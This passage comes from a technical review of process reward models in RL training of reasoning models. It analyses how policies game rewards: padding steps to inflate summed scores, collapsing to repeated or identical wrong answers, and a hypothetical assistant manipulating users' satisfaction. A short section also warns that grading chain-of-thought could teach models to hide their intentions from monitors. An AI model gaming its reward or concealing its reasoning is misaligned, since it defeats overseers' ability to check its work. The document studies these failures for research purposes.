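The fallback uses the PRM only for groups with no correct answer, so PRM scores can't outweigh a correct answer. But such groups are common. With eight solutions per problem, a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time fails all eight attempts with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters produced no correct solution for 45.6% of the MATH training problems before training, and for 39.9% after one epoch of GRPO. PRM scores would therefore determine the update on about two problems in five.

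When the fallback applies, each step's return is the sum of its own score and all later ones. The algorithm subtracts the average return over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. This is close to the summed return that caused step inflation. Suppose one wrong solution has two steps, another has four, and every step scores 0.5. The advantages are:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
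|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step solution | −0.16 | −1.09 | | |
| Four-step solution | +1.72 | +0.78 | −0.16 | −1.09 |

The longer solution gets the only positive advantages, although its steps are no better.

The paper proves that the advantages resist one kind of reward hacking. They don't change if a policy's behaviour adds the same amount to every return for a problem, or multiplies every return by the same positive number. Few realistic exploits do this. If the PRM overrates every step by 0.1, the return at the start of a ten-step solution rises by 1.0 but the return at its last step rises by only 0.1, so the advantages change. A uniform increase would also cancel out in GRPO with a single PRM score per solution, because GRPO subtracts the average score.

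Scoring solutions with a second PRM gives better evidence. The researchers trained policies on hard problems, then scored the policies' solutions with both the Qwen PRM used in training and *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM, which the policies had not trained against.

| Training reward | Qwen PRM | *Math-Shepherd* PRM | Verified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Fallback | 0.201 | 0.142 | 0.016 |

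The policy trained on the product of the step scores scored highly only under the PRM it had trained against. The fallback policy's scores varied less between PRMs, which suggests that it relied less on the quirks of one PRM. But neither policy solved more than 2% of these problems, so the step scores had not yet led to many correct answers where verified rewards provided no signal.

### Updating the PRM during training

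The gate, the filter and the fallback all use a fixed scorer, which can become less accurate as the policy changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) introduces PRIME, which keeps training the PRM on the policy's latest solutions. Labelling each step of those solutions would be expensive, so PRIME uses an implicit PRM, which needs only outcome labels. The implicit PRM scores each step using the ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to it.

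In each round, the policy generates several solutions to every problem, and a program checks the answers. The PRM scores the solutions, and the results of the checks serve as labels for updating it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the policy's advantage combines the returns from the process scores with the outcome reward. The baseline for each solution is the average over the other solutions to the same problem. If one of four solutions is correct, the outcome part of its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong solution gets 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33.

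The PRM update uses a standard classification loss. It converts a solution's total score r(y) into a probability of being correct:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(y)))

For a wrong solution, the update pushes r(y) down in proportion to p. A wrong solution with a score of 2 has p ≈ 0.88, and one with a score of −2 has p ≈ 0.12, so the update pushes the first score down about seven times as hard. If the policy finds a phrase that earns wrong solutions high scores, those solutions soon become training examples that lower the phrase's score.

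PRIME tested the updates by comparing an updated PRM with a frozen one. The frozen PRM was accurate at first at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed, while the updated PRM became more accurate. The fixed and retrained reward models in the critique-writing experiments differed in much the same way.

An updated PRM still learns only from whether answers are correct, so an exploit that accompanies correct answers, such as harmless padding, never receives a negative label. For the same reason, PRIME can redistribute credit among steps but has no independent information about whether the reasoning is sound. Ye and colleagues similarly object that PRMs trained alongside the policy in this way lack accurate process scores. Yuan and colleagues found that adding *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels did not improve their implicit PRM, but those labels also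 came from final answers, so the result doesn't show whether human step labels would help.

### Fading the process reward

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* keeps the sum but ends it partway through training. The policy, Qwen3.5-9B, edits movie trailers over many turns. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, judges each turn three times as −1, 0 or +1, and the training code averages the results. The advantage at turn t is

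Aₜ = A_outcome + λ · A_process,ₜ

The process term compares a turn's score with those of other attempts at the same task and the same turn number. This avoids the problem of using one baseline for all positions. The weight λ is 0.5 up to update 20. From there to update 30, it is

λ = 0.5 · (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

where u is the number of the update. The weight is down to 0.06 by update 25 and reaches zero at update 30.

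The judge's instructions are a likelier explanation than summing for why the fixed-weight policy wasted so many turns, since each turn receives only its own process score. The judge was told to give +1 for obtaining new, relevant information, which an agent can keep doing by inspecting more footage. With a fixed weight, the agent averaged 82 turns and 166 tool calls per task, compared with 45 turns and 52 calls under outcome rewards alone. Fading the weight reduced these averages to 57 turns and about 100 calls. The policy kept some of the habits that the judge had rewarded, but only 6.2% of attempts ran out of room.

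Across all 81 test tasks, the average score was 0.413 with outcome rewards alone, 0.334 with a fixed process weight and 0.447 with fading. On the three shorter types of task, fading made almost no difference, with an average of 0.568 against 0.559. Nearly 90% of the overall gain came from the longest type, Fine Cut, in which the agent adds sound and transitions to a rough edit. Fading raised the Fine Cut score from 0.201 to 0.293, and even the fixed weight raised it to 0.239.

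A possible reason is that long attempts mix good and bad turns, but an outcome reward gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage. On Fine Cut, the judge rated 17% of the untrained model's turns as good and 36% as bad. On the other types, it rated 43% to 55% as good and at most 12% as bad, so treating all turns alike does less harm there.

### How much the process scores add

The table compares each design with training on the outcome reward alone. For PROF, it uses the PROF-POS variant for every policy, because picking the better variant for each would favour the method. The fallback's averages come from its benchmark scores, and the trailer-editing scores range from 0 to 100.

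| Design | Policy | Task | Outcome reward only | With process scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | Code | 54.9 | 58.5 | 3.6 |
| Gate | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 48.0 | 51.5 | 3.5 |
| PROF | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 37.2 | 40.2 | 3.0 |
| PROF | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 49.9 | 50.6 | 0.7 |
| PROF | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 23.6 | 25.4 | 1.8 |
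| Fallback | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Mathematics | 24.8 | 27.8 | 3.0 |
| Fallback | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 42.0 | 43.6 | 1.6 |
| Fading | Qwen3.5-9B | Trailer editing | 41.3 | 44.7 | 3.4 |

The gains are all small, and several depend on very few problems. *VeriGate* reports improvements of about 20% and 12%, which are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. The score on one test rose from 15.1% to 27.7%, and this relative gain of 83.5% dominates the first average. About 70% of the 1.6-point gain comes from four problems, one on AIME and three on AMC.

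The fallback's lead also depends on the baseline. Dr.GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO that uses only verified rewards, averaged 26.6% with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Against this baseline, the fallback leads by 1.2 points instead of 3.0, so better tuning of the verified reward could account for much of the apparent benefit of step scores.

The gate's results have a similar weakness. Nearly half of its gain on code comes from seven problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and two AIME problems account for 2.2 points of its 3.5-point gain on mathematics. The gate also helped when Fan and colleagues used the same scorer with a different policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose LiveCodeBench average rose from 32.5% to 36.1%. This makes it less likely that the gains were pure luck.

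PROF has the most reliable measurements, since each score averages 16 answers per problem, and PROF-POS improved all three policies. It still averaged 51.0% on the 7-billion-parameter policy with a much weaker PRM, a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the benefit depends on the variant, as PROF-BOTH reached 51.7% on that policy with the stronger PRM but scored 0.9 points below GRPO on Llama.

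Fan and colleagues' mathematics results allow a rough comparison for PRIME. They list a published PRIME model with 7 billion parameters at 48.2% and their own policy, trained with GRPO on verified answers, at 48.0%. The two models came from separate projects, so this doesn't isolate the effect of PRIME, but a good GRPO run can evidently reach about the same level.

The evidence for fading comes from one training run per setting. The researchers tested each final policy four times, which reduces the noise in its score but does not show how much a second training run would differ. The other gains in the table also lack a measure of variation between training runs, which could easily account for a difference of one or two points. The results make a small benefit likely, but none of the gains is large enough to trust as an estimate of what a new training run would gain over a well-tuned verified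 reward.

The evidence that restricting the PRM prevents damage is much stronger. In the *VeriGate* experiments with the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, training on the product of step scores gave an average accuracy of 10.0%, while using the same product only when all answers were wrong gave 26.7%. Removing the restriction from the full method lowered its average from 27.8% to 21.7%. Both differences, 16.7 and 6.1 points, are larger than any gain over outcome rewards in the table.

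### The need for a checkable outcome

These methods share the main limitation of verified rewards, which is that someone must be able to check the outcome. The gate needs tests, PROF needs correct solutions to be separated from wrong ones, and the fallback applies only when all the answers are known to be wrong. PRIME needs labels to update its PRM. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME works only with outcomes that are either right or wrong, which rules out tasks with partial credit. The paper's own implicit PRM learns from pairs of attempts instead, so it requires only a judgment of which attempt did better, though that judgment must still be trustworthy.

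PROF and PRIME both require more computation than ordinary training on verified answers. PROF generates more solutions than it trains on and scores them all with a PRM. It discards half before the update, which saves some training time, and with about the same total computation it still beat GRPO by almost 2 points on the 7-billion-parameter policy. PRIME trains a second language model alongside the policy.

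An essay or a piece of advice has no reference answer, so a learned judge would have to supply the outcome reward. This was already the case on Fine Cut, where Gemini 3.1 Pro alone judged the finished edits. The process scores came from a different Gemini model, and the two may rate the same kinds of trailers highly. The largest gain from fading could therefore partly reflect this overlap, and there was no verified answer to test that.

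## Whether step scores are easier to exploit than verified answers

A PRM differs from an answer check in two ways that most comparisons don't separate. It is dense, giving a reward at every step, while an answer check is sparse. It is also learned, so its scores are predictions rather than the result of a fixed rule. The judge that scored finished trailer edits was learned but not dense, since it was a language model that could be wrong but gave only one verdict per attempt. The policy can exploit errors in a learned score, and a dense reward can let it benefit from them repeatedly.

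### Four kinds of reward

| | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | An ORM's score for the whole solution | A PRM's step scores, added up |
| Verified | A check of the final answer | A proof checker's verdict on each step |

Gao and colleagues tested three of these four cells with one small model. Adding summed step scores to verified answers ruined the policy, while adding an ORM's score changed little. They suspect the ORM had little effect because it only estimates whether an answer is correct, which the answer check already determines.

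Sparse rewards also fail when the answer isn't verified. The ORM run in *ScalePRM* collapsed near step 400. Rahman and colleagues also tried a reward that used no trained grader and treated the most common answer among 16 solutions as correct. Training with this reward initially kept pace with training on verified answers, but it collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. GRPO makes this hard to escape because it gives every solution in a group an advantage of zero when their rewards are identical.

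The remaining combination, a reward that is both verified and dense, is easiest to achieve in formal mathematics. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof step only if it follows from the rules of logic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses Lean's checks to assign credit to individual steps. A policy cannot get an invalid step past Lean, but Lean also accepts valid steps that achieve nothing. For example, rewriting a + b as b + a and back takes two valid steps. If each valid step added 0.1 to the return, fifty such round trips would add 10 without proving anything.

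A policy can exploit a dense reward even when every step score is correct, if it can accumulate those scores without limit. The bicycle agent of 1998 did this, although no learned model scored its riding.

### More scores, and a bias that repeats

Step scores may be easier to exploit because a PRM scores every step, while an ORM scores each solution only once. If each score has an independent 1% chance of being far too high, the PRM badly overrates at least one step in about 33% of 40-step solutions, while the ORM badly overrates 1% of them. The policy therefore encounters the PRM's errors much more often, and training reinforces the overrated steps.

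A small bias also adds up. The table shows what happens when a reward model scores everything 0.05 too high.

| Steps in the solution | Extra return, summed step scores | Extra return, one score per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.05 |

With Gao and colleagues' weights, the bias adds 40% as much reward as a correct answer over 40 steps, and just as much as a correct answer over 100. An error of 0.05 would hardly show up in a PRM benchmark.

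If all solutions had 40 steps, the bias would do no harm, because it would add 2.0 to both the score and the baseline, and subtracting the baseline would cancel it. But the policy controls the number of steps. An 80-step solution gets 2.0 more from the bias than a 40-step one, so a constant error per step becomes a reward for length. An answer check rewards each solution only once, so the policy can change its answer but can't collect the reward repeatedly by adding steps.

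### What this argument leaves out

The repetition comes from summing the step scores. Under the minimum or the mean, a bias of 0.05 on every step raises a solution's score by 0.05, whatever its length. The minimum also makes errors harder to exploit in long solutions, because the policy gains only if the PRM overrates every weak step. In a one-step solution, the PRM has to overrate only one step, and consistent with this, the runs scored by the minimum ended in single lines and empty responses.

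Answer checkers also make mistakes. In Cheng and colleagues' late collapse, the checker gave full reward to responses that repeated themselves up to the length limit. A checker that evaluates only the final answer also rewards correct guesses, so a policy that guesses at random on four-option questions earns a quarter of the full reward on average. These errors are less dangerous than a PRM's in one respect, because a wrongly accepted answer earns at most 1 however long the solution is, whereas summed step scores have no such limit.

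Uesato and colleagues give a reason to think step rewards should be harder to exploit. They consider an assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If training rewards the assistant for users' total satisfaction, it may steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If each action's reward instead depends only on a person's separate judgement of that action, the assistant gains nothing from making later judgements more favourable.

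This protection holds if training credits each action with only its own score. If training adds later scores to the return, an early step is also rewarded for whatever raises those scores, and the incentive comes back. Summing a PRM's scores therefore gives up the main safety advantage that Uesato and colleagues claim for process feedback.

### Whether learning needs step-level feedback

A reason to accept the risks of step scores would be that learning from outcomes alone is much harder. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it isn't. They compare two datasets of attempts at a task. One records the true reward for every step, and the other records only the total. Their method turns the second kind of data into the first:

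1. Split the attempts into two halves.
2. On one half, fit a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the rewards in an attempt add up as closely as possible to its recorded total.
3. Use this function to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half.
4. Run any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

The main theorem limits how far the fitted rewards can misjudge a policy π:

| Ĵ(π) − J(π) | ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

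J(π) is the policy's true average total reward, and Ĵ(π) is the average according to the fitted function. H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. The sign ≲ leaves out a constant. C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did so.

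Surprisingly, totals contain enough information to detect errors in individual step scores. A fitted function could overrate the first step by 0.4 and underrate the second by 0.4, and the total would still match. But if many routes lead through the same situation, the overrated first step also appears with other continuations, where the errors no longer cancel and the totals don't match. Only a fixed shift between earlier and later steps can remain undetected, and it is harmless because it leaves the totals unchanged.

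So, for the same coverage, the amount of outcome data needed is greater than the amount of step data by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps, H. That factor can still be large, since the bound on the data required grows eightfold when H doubles and everything else stays fixed.

The conditions matter more for language models. The theorem assumes a fixed dataset, but reinforcement learning for reasoning keeps generating new solutions, a case Jia and colleagues leave to future work. The theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. Coverage is the hardest condition to meet because the "situation" at each point in a written solution is all the text so far. Two different openings never lead to the same situation, so C has to compare whole solutions.

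Suppose a new policy is 1.5 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps. In a task where different sequences of steps can lead to the same state, C can stay near 1.5. In written text, C is at least 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300, so the bound requires about 2,200 times as much data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss training on tokens. Their result is a good reason to doubt that step labels are necessary in principle, but it gives little reassurance about long written solutions.

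The theorem also does not directly cover reward hacking, because both datasets record true rewards. The second part of the paper is more relevant. It analyzes training that uses estimates of future success as step rewards, as with Monte Carlo labels. Even exact estimates can lead to the wrong policy, which loses at least a third of the maximum reward in Jia and colleagues' example. Using advantages, the change in expected success at each step, preserves the best policy.

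A smaller example, a two-step task with partial credit, shows why. Completing route A earns 0.6 credit and completing route B earns 1.0, but the model used for the estimates usually fails route B's second step. It starts each route half the time.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected credit after step 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Credit after step 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Sum of the estimates | 1.2 | 1.1 |
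| Sum of the advantages | 0.25 | 0.65 |

Adding up the success estimates favours route A even though every number in the table is exact, which is a theoretical reason to be wary of such sums even when the PRM makes no mistakes. Adding up the advantages favours route B, because the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the final credit minus 0.35, the expected credit at the start. The same cancellation makes potential-based rewards safe.

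When the advantages come from a learned model, the guarantee's usefulness again depends on coverage. The model may be accurate on average over its training data, but the guarantee weakens as the policy shifts toward actions that are rare in those data. If "Thank you." made up one in a million of the training responses, a policy that always writes it would have a coverage ratio of a million.

### Step-level credit from verified answers

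Some step-level credit is already present in ordinary training on verified answers. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves this for groups in which several solutions begin with the same text. Suppose a policy writes four solutions, three of them with the same opening line:

| Solution | Opening | Verified reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shared | 1 | +1 |
| B | Shared | 0 | −1 |
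| C | Shared | 0 | −1 |
| D | Different | 1 | +1 |

The shared line appears in three solutions, so the update counts it three times, with advantages of +1, −1 and −1 that sum to −1. A PRM that scored the line by its success rate, 1/3, would have the same effect. Subtracting the group average of 1/2 from that score and dividing by the standard deviation of 1/2 gives an advantage of −1/3, which also sums to −1 over the three solutions. GRPO therefore behaves as if it had a PRM that scores each shared opening by the fraction of solutions starting with it that succeed.

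The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights every token in the group equally. The original GRPO divides each solution's contribution by its length, so copies of the same opening in solutions of different lengths get different weights, and the equality no longer holds.

This hidden PRM is a counterexample to the idea that step-level credit is inherently easy to exploit. It is dense, but it has no learned scorer to exploit, and padding doesn't raise the score. An empty opening line scores well only if the solutions that begin with it reach correct answers. The scores also can't go out of date, because they come from the current policy's own solutions.

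The paper's findings don't show that a separate PRM is unnecessary, though the paper suggests they reduce the need for one. The theorem describes the same update in two ways, so it adds no information to the reward. Once a solution diverges from the others, all its remaining tokens receive the same advantage, so a sound line 8 is penalized as much as a mistake in line 9. A group with no correct answers still gives the policy nothing to learn from.

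The paper also measured how often solutions to the same problem have overlapping openings. With six solutions per problem, 99.8% of groups (all but 12 of 6,700) had some overlap that created separate steps. A group qualifies if two of its solutions share even one more opening token than all six do, so this figure alone doesn't show that much of the text gets step-level credit. The proportion of tokens in shared openings is better evidence, and it rose sharply as validation accuracy levelled off.

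The analysis also reveals a flaw in GRPO. In the example, solution A is correct, but training makes its first line less likely, with triple weight, because B and C failed. The proposed correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of solutions that share it, so the total push against that line falls from −1 to −1/3. In a toy task, a small model had to find the best path through a binary tree, where other paths with the same first turn earned −1. Over the last 50 training steps, averaged across five runs, models trained with ordinary GRPO never took the best path, while those trained with λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time.

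On five mathematics benchmarks, the correction raised average accuracy in three of four settings. The largest gain, from 48.4% to 55.8%, is partly due to a weak baseline, because the same model scored 51.8% before any training.

### The early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues' 2022 experiments on grade-school problems are still unusual in measuring answers and reasoning separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correct-answer solutions in which human raters found at least one wrong step. The table covers policies with 70 billion parameters that had first learned to imitate human-written solutions. The last two columns give results after a reward model chose among 96 solutions. That model was the PRM for the PRM-trained policy and an ORM for the others.

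| Reward in training | Final-answer error, greedy (%) | Final-answer error, selected (%) | Trace error, selected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Verified answers | 35.0 | 14.2 | 3.7 |
| ORM | 31.2 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| PRM | 34.4 | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The PRM brought little benefit over verified answers when the policy answered without selection. The ORM, a sparse learned reward, did best in that setting, ahead of both verified answers and the dense PRM. The trace error rates are too close to tell the methods apart. For the PRM-trained policy, the rate is 0.5% if both raters must find a mistake and 7.1% if one is enough.

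The policies' reasoning differed more when they started from a few worked examples, without learning from the full set of human solutions. Trace error was 12.4% after training on verified answers and 5.5% after training on an ORM's scores. This is the best early evidence that a correct answer is an incomplete training target. The paper's summary overstates this evidence by giving 12.4% as the lowest trace error for any policy trained directly on final answers. Its results include the 3.7% in the table above, from a policy that had also learned from human solutions.

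The ORM improved reasoning even though its labels record only whether the final answer was right. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own kind of label only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold in other domains. The PRM started from the ORM's parameters and learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, so the two reward models were closely related, and comparing them is a weak test of dense against sparse rewards.

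The experiment was also unlikely to show step inflation. Training with the PRM treated each step as a separate episode, so it never added up scores across steps, and solutions had at most 15 steps. The researchers also chose the best of the five training rounds by its error on the test problems, which makes all the trained policies look slightly better than they were.

*Math-Shepherd* later reported a more favourable result for step scores, finding that PPO was more accurate with a reward after each step than with an ORM. Both rewards were learned, as in the *DeepSeekMath* comparison, so the result suggests only that step scores can help when every available reward is learned.

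### Later comparisons and what confounds them

The table lists later results from training on mathematics. All figures are accuracy in percent, but they come from different tests, so only the two numbers in each row are comparable.

| Work | Learned reward | Verified answers only | With the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Summed step scores, added to verified answers | 30.6 | 11.2 |
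| Gao and colleagues | ORM score, added to verified answers | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| *VeriGate* | Product of step scores alone | 24.8 | 10.0 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Minimum step score alone, 1.5-billion-parameter policy | 40.6 | 40.3 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Minimum step score alone, unsupervised PRM | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Rahman and colleagues | One verdict per solution, from a PRM with reasons | 43.9 | 47.4 |

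The losses reach 19 points, while the best gains are about 4. The two gains also come from very different designs. Gadetsky and colleagues used bounded step scores, which led to collapse with their supervised PRM, while Rahman and colleagues used a sparse reward.

Their other graders help separate the effect of grading quality from the effect of density. On the three benchmarks they tracked during training, the PRM with reasons reached 41.1%, verified answers 38%, the PRM without reasons 34.0% and the ORM 33.5%. All three learned graders gave one verdict per solution, so the 7-point gap between the best and the other two must come from how they judged solutions. That gap is larger than either gain in the table.

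No study in the table varies the reward's density independently of whether the reward is learned. Gao and colleagues come closest, but they trained their ORM and PRM on different labels. A proper test would train the same policy under all four kinds of reward, with equal tuning effort and several runs for each.

PURE's comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the PRM-only runs also used half the learning rate of the runs with verified answers. The verified baseline looks sound, since it averaged 43.8% and 48.3% on the two 7-billion-parameter models, compared with 43.1% and 48.0% for SimpleRL-Zoo, a separate project with a similar recipe.

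Reporting the best checkpoint favours erratic runs. If a run's score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points between checkpoints, the best of ten will be about 3 points above its average through luck alone. Small benchmarks make this worse. For its Qwen model, *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* reports standard errors of about 7 points on AMC 2023 and 7 to 9 points on AIME 2024. Each test counts for a fifth of the usual five-test average, so a lead of 2 or 3 points can easily disappear on other problems.

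Nearly all the policies are Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that some Qwen mathematics models improve even when the reward carries no information about correctness. An improvement over the starting model is therefore poor evidence that the policy learned anything from the PRM. Comparing PRM training with training on verified answers is more robust because both runs can benefit from the same effect, but a shared gain could hide a real difference between the rewards.

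Rahman and colleagues' run with random rewards makes such an artefact unlikely in their case, but PURE's main results include no such control. Another check is to test Llama models, which can respond very differently. In the λ-GRPO experiments, ordinary GRPO without a KL penalty raised the score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model only from 8.1% to 8.4%.

Answer checks may also look better in mathematics than they would in other fields. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting higher satisfaction. Training on outcomes would then reinforce behaviour that a judge of individual steps might catch.

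## Why many laboratories dropped learned process rewards

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, trained a mathematics model on step scores in early 2024 but had stopped using them by January 2025. Its reports from those two dates are the best public record of why a laboratory might drop them.

### DeepSeek's change of course

For *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek labelled steps using *Math-Shepherd*'s method and found that a learned score for each step worked better than one for the whole solution. It capped solutions at 1,024 tokens. It also retrained the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning, mixing in 10% of the old data, and accuracy rose, mostly in the first round. DeepSeek therefore already had some experience keeping a learned reward up to date.

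In 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, along with R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward for R1-Zero that consists mainly of two rules. One checks the final answer, or runs tests if the answer is code. The other checks that the model has put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model to score R1-Zero's outcomes or steps. It had found that such a model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, and retraining one takes extra computation and complicates the pipeline.

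The report lists PRMs under "Unsuccessful Attempts" and gives three reasons. The first is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. School algebra divides naturally into lines, but R1-Zero's solutions grew to thousands of tokens and included doubts and changes of plan. In one example, an intermediate version of the model tries to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides, rearranges, squares again, then breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts over. It isn't clear whether the interruption counts as a step. If a restart like this followed a real mistake, a PRM that judges whether all the steps so far are correct would have to mark the restart as wrong, even if it led to a correct solution.

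DeepSeek also found it hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and human labelling is difficult to scale. The company had estimated in *DeepSeekMath* that about 20% of the human labels in PRM800K were wrong.

DeepSeek's remaining reason is that a learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and needs retraining. This is a much stronger claim than the one it makes about learned rewards in general, where it says "may", and it supports the stronger claim only by citing earlier research.

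DeepSeek found process reward models (PRMs) good at reranking a model's top responses and guiding a search, but considered these advantages too limited to justify the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It also cautioned that its failures do not mean that PRMs cannot produce good reasoning models.

DeepSeek ran into a similar difficulty in its failed attempt to use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions and extends the promising ones. The search requires a value model to score unfinished work, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that was fine-grained enough.

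### What the report leaves open

DeepSeek published no training curve, accuracy figure or sample output for its PRM attempt. It also did not say which policy it trained, where the step labels came from or how it combined the scores. The last omission matters most because *DeepSeekMath* had summed normalised step scores, and Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed under that rule after two good epochs. If DeepSeek used that rule again, its failure is little evidence against bounded rewards such as min-form credit or Clip.

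A later, longer version of the report moves the passage on PRMs to an appendix without changing its wording. It adds that early in the project, DeepSeek trained models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more improved substantially.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, notes that DeepSeek dates its abandoned attempts only to the early stages of the project. The PRM attempt may therefore have used one of the small models that gained little from reinforcement learning anyway. Size can't fully explain why those models gained so little, though, because a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared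 with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version.

In the longer version, DeepSeek accepts some uses of a model as a judge. It names two kinds of reward that resist hacking well: rules, and a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. It considers the second kind effective for short, well-defined answers but much less so for open-ended writing. R1's final training stage also used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no rule could check the response.

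### Hacking, cost and the success of answer checks

Reward hacking is a reason to avoid any learned reward, including an outcome reward model (ORM). It helps explain why DeepSeek preferred rule-based rewards, but not why it would reject step scores in particular. Answer checks can be hacked too, as in PURE's late collapse, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) is about reward hacking under verifiable rewards.

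The work of labelling, by contrast, is specific to step scores and rises steeply with solution length. The table gives estimates of the compute needed for Monte Carlo labelling with eight completions per step, assuming that each step takes 100 tokens and each completion is as long as the rest of the original solution.

| | 1,000-token solution | 8,800-token solution |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 88 |
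| Tokens in the completions | 36,000 | 3.1 million |
| Cost relative to writing the solution | 36 times | 348 times |

The shorter solution is close to *DeepSeekMath*'s length cap, and the longer one is about as long as R1's average solution on a set of competition problems from 2024. A solution 8.8 times as long takes about 85 times as much work to label, and retraining the PRM requires new labels. But the labeling work alone doesn't rule out step scores, because an implicit PRM needs no step labels.

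The strongest reason was probably the success of rewards based on verified answers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, a gain of 55 points, without any learned reward. The hybrid methods described earlier added less than 4 points over training on outcome rewards alone. They used much smaller models, so a PRM might have helped R1-Zero more, but the gain would have had to be large to justify the labelling, scoring and retraining.

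R1-Zero's starting model was also good enough to learn from answers alone. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.844¹⁶ ≈ 0.93. But 15.6% is an average that may include problems the model never solves, so the true share of useful groups would be lower. Even so, *VeriGate*'s small policy was much worse off, because it failed every attempt at nearly half of its training problems. Stronger starting models produce fewer all-wrong groups, which are where step scores can help most.

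Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, made a similar decision at about the same time. It trained Kimi k1.5 without PRMs, value functions or Monte Carlo tree search, and presented this as a simple method that still produced competitive results. Moonshot argued that a good reasoning model didn't need these techniques, which is different from finding that PRMs had damaged training.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds two explanations for R1's design that DeepSeek does not give. The first is that GRPO already shows which strategies work by comparing whole solutions. This is only partly convincing, because such comparisons reveal little about individual steps. The second is that R1 would not have learned to correct itself if training had rewarded each step. This is plausible for a PRM that penalises everything after a mistake, but a PRM that credits corrections might encourage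 self-correction.

### Keeping the reasoning readable for monitors

Some laboratories have a separate reason not to score written reasoning, also called the chain of thought. People and programs read it to detect misbehaviour, and a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide its real intentions. OpenAI says it aims to avoid grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning and is working to prevent accidental grading. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses cases in which graders accidentally had access to the chain of thought during the training of recent OpenAI models.

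In 2023, OpenAI argued that rewarding reasoning steps benefits alignment. Scoring the steps might teach a model to reason in ways that people endorse, but it might also teach the model to write such reasoning without using it. This second risk applies to accurate PRMs as well as poor ones, so better step labels would not remove it.

### How many laboratories?

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a laboratory trying learned process rewards for reasoning and then dropping them. Moonshot also did without them, but that doesn't show it had used them before. Alibaba's Qwen team was still building process reward models in January 2025, but its published tests covered finding errors and choosing among finished solutions.

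Closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the rewards they use in training. The evidence that many laboratories dropped learned process rewards therefore comes mostly from open reports, and it is more reliable for published training methods than for the whole industry.

### Selection and long tasks

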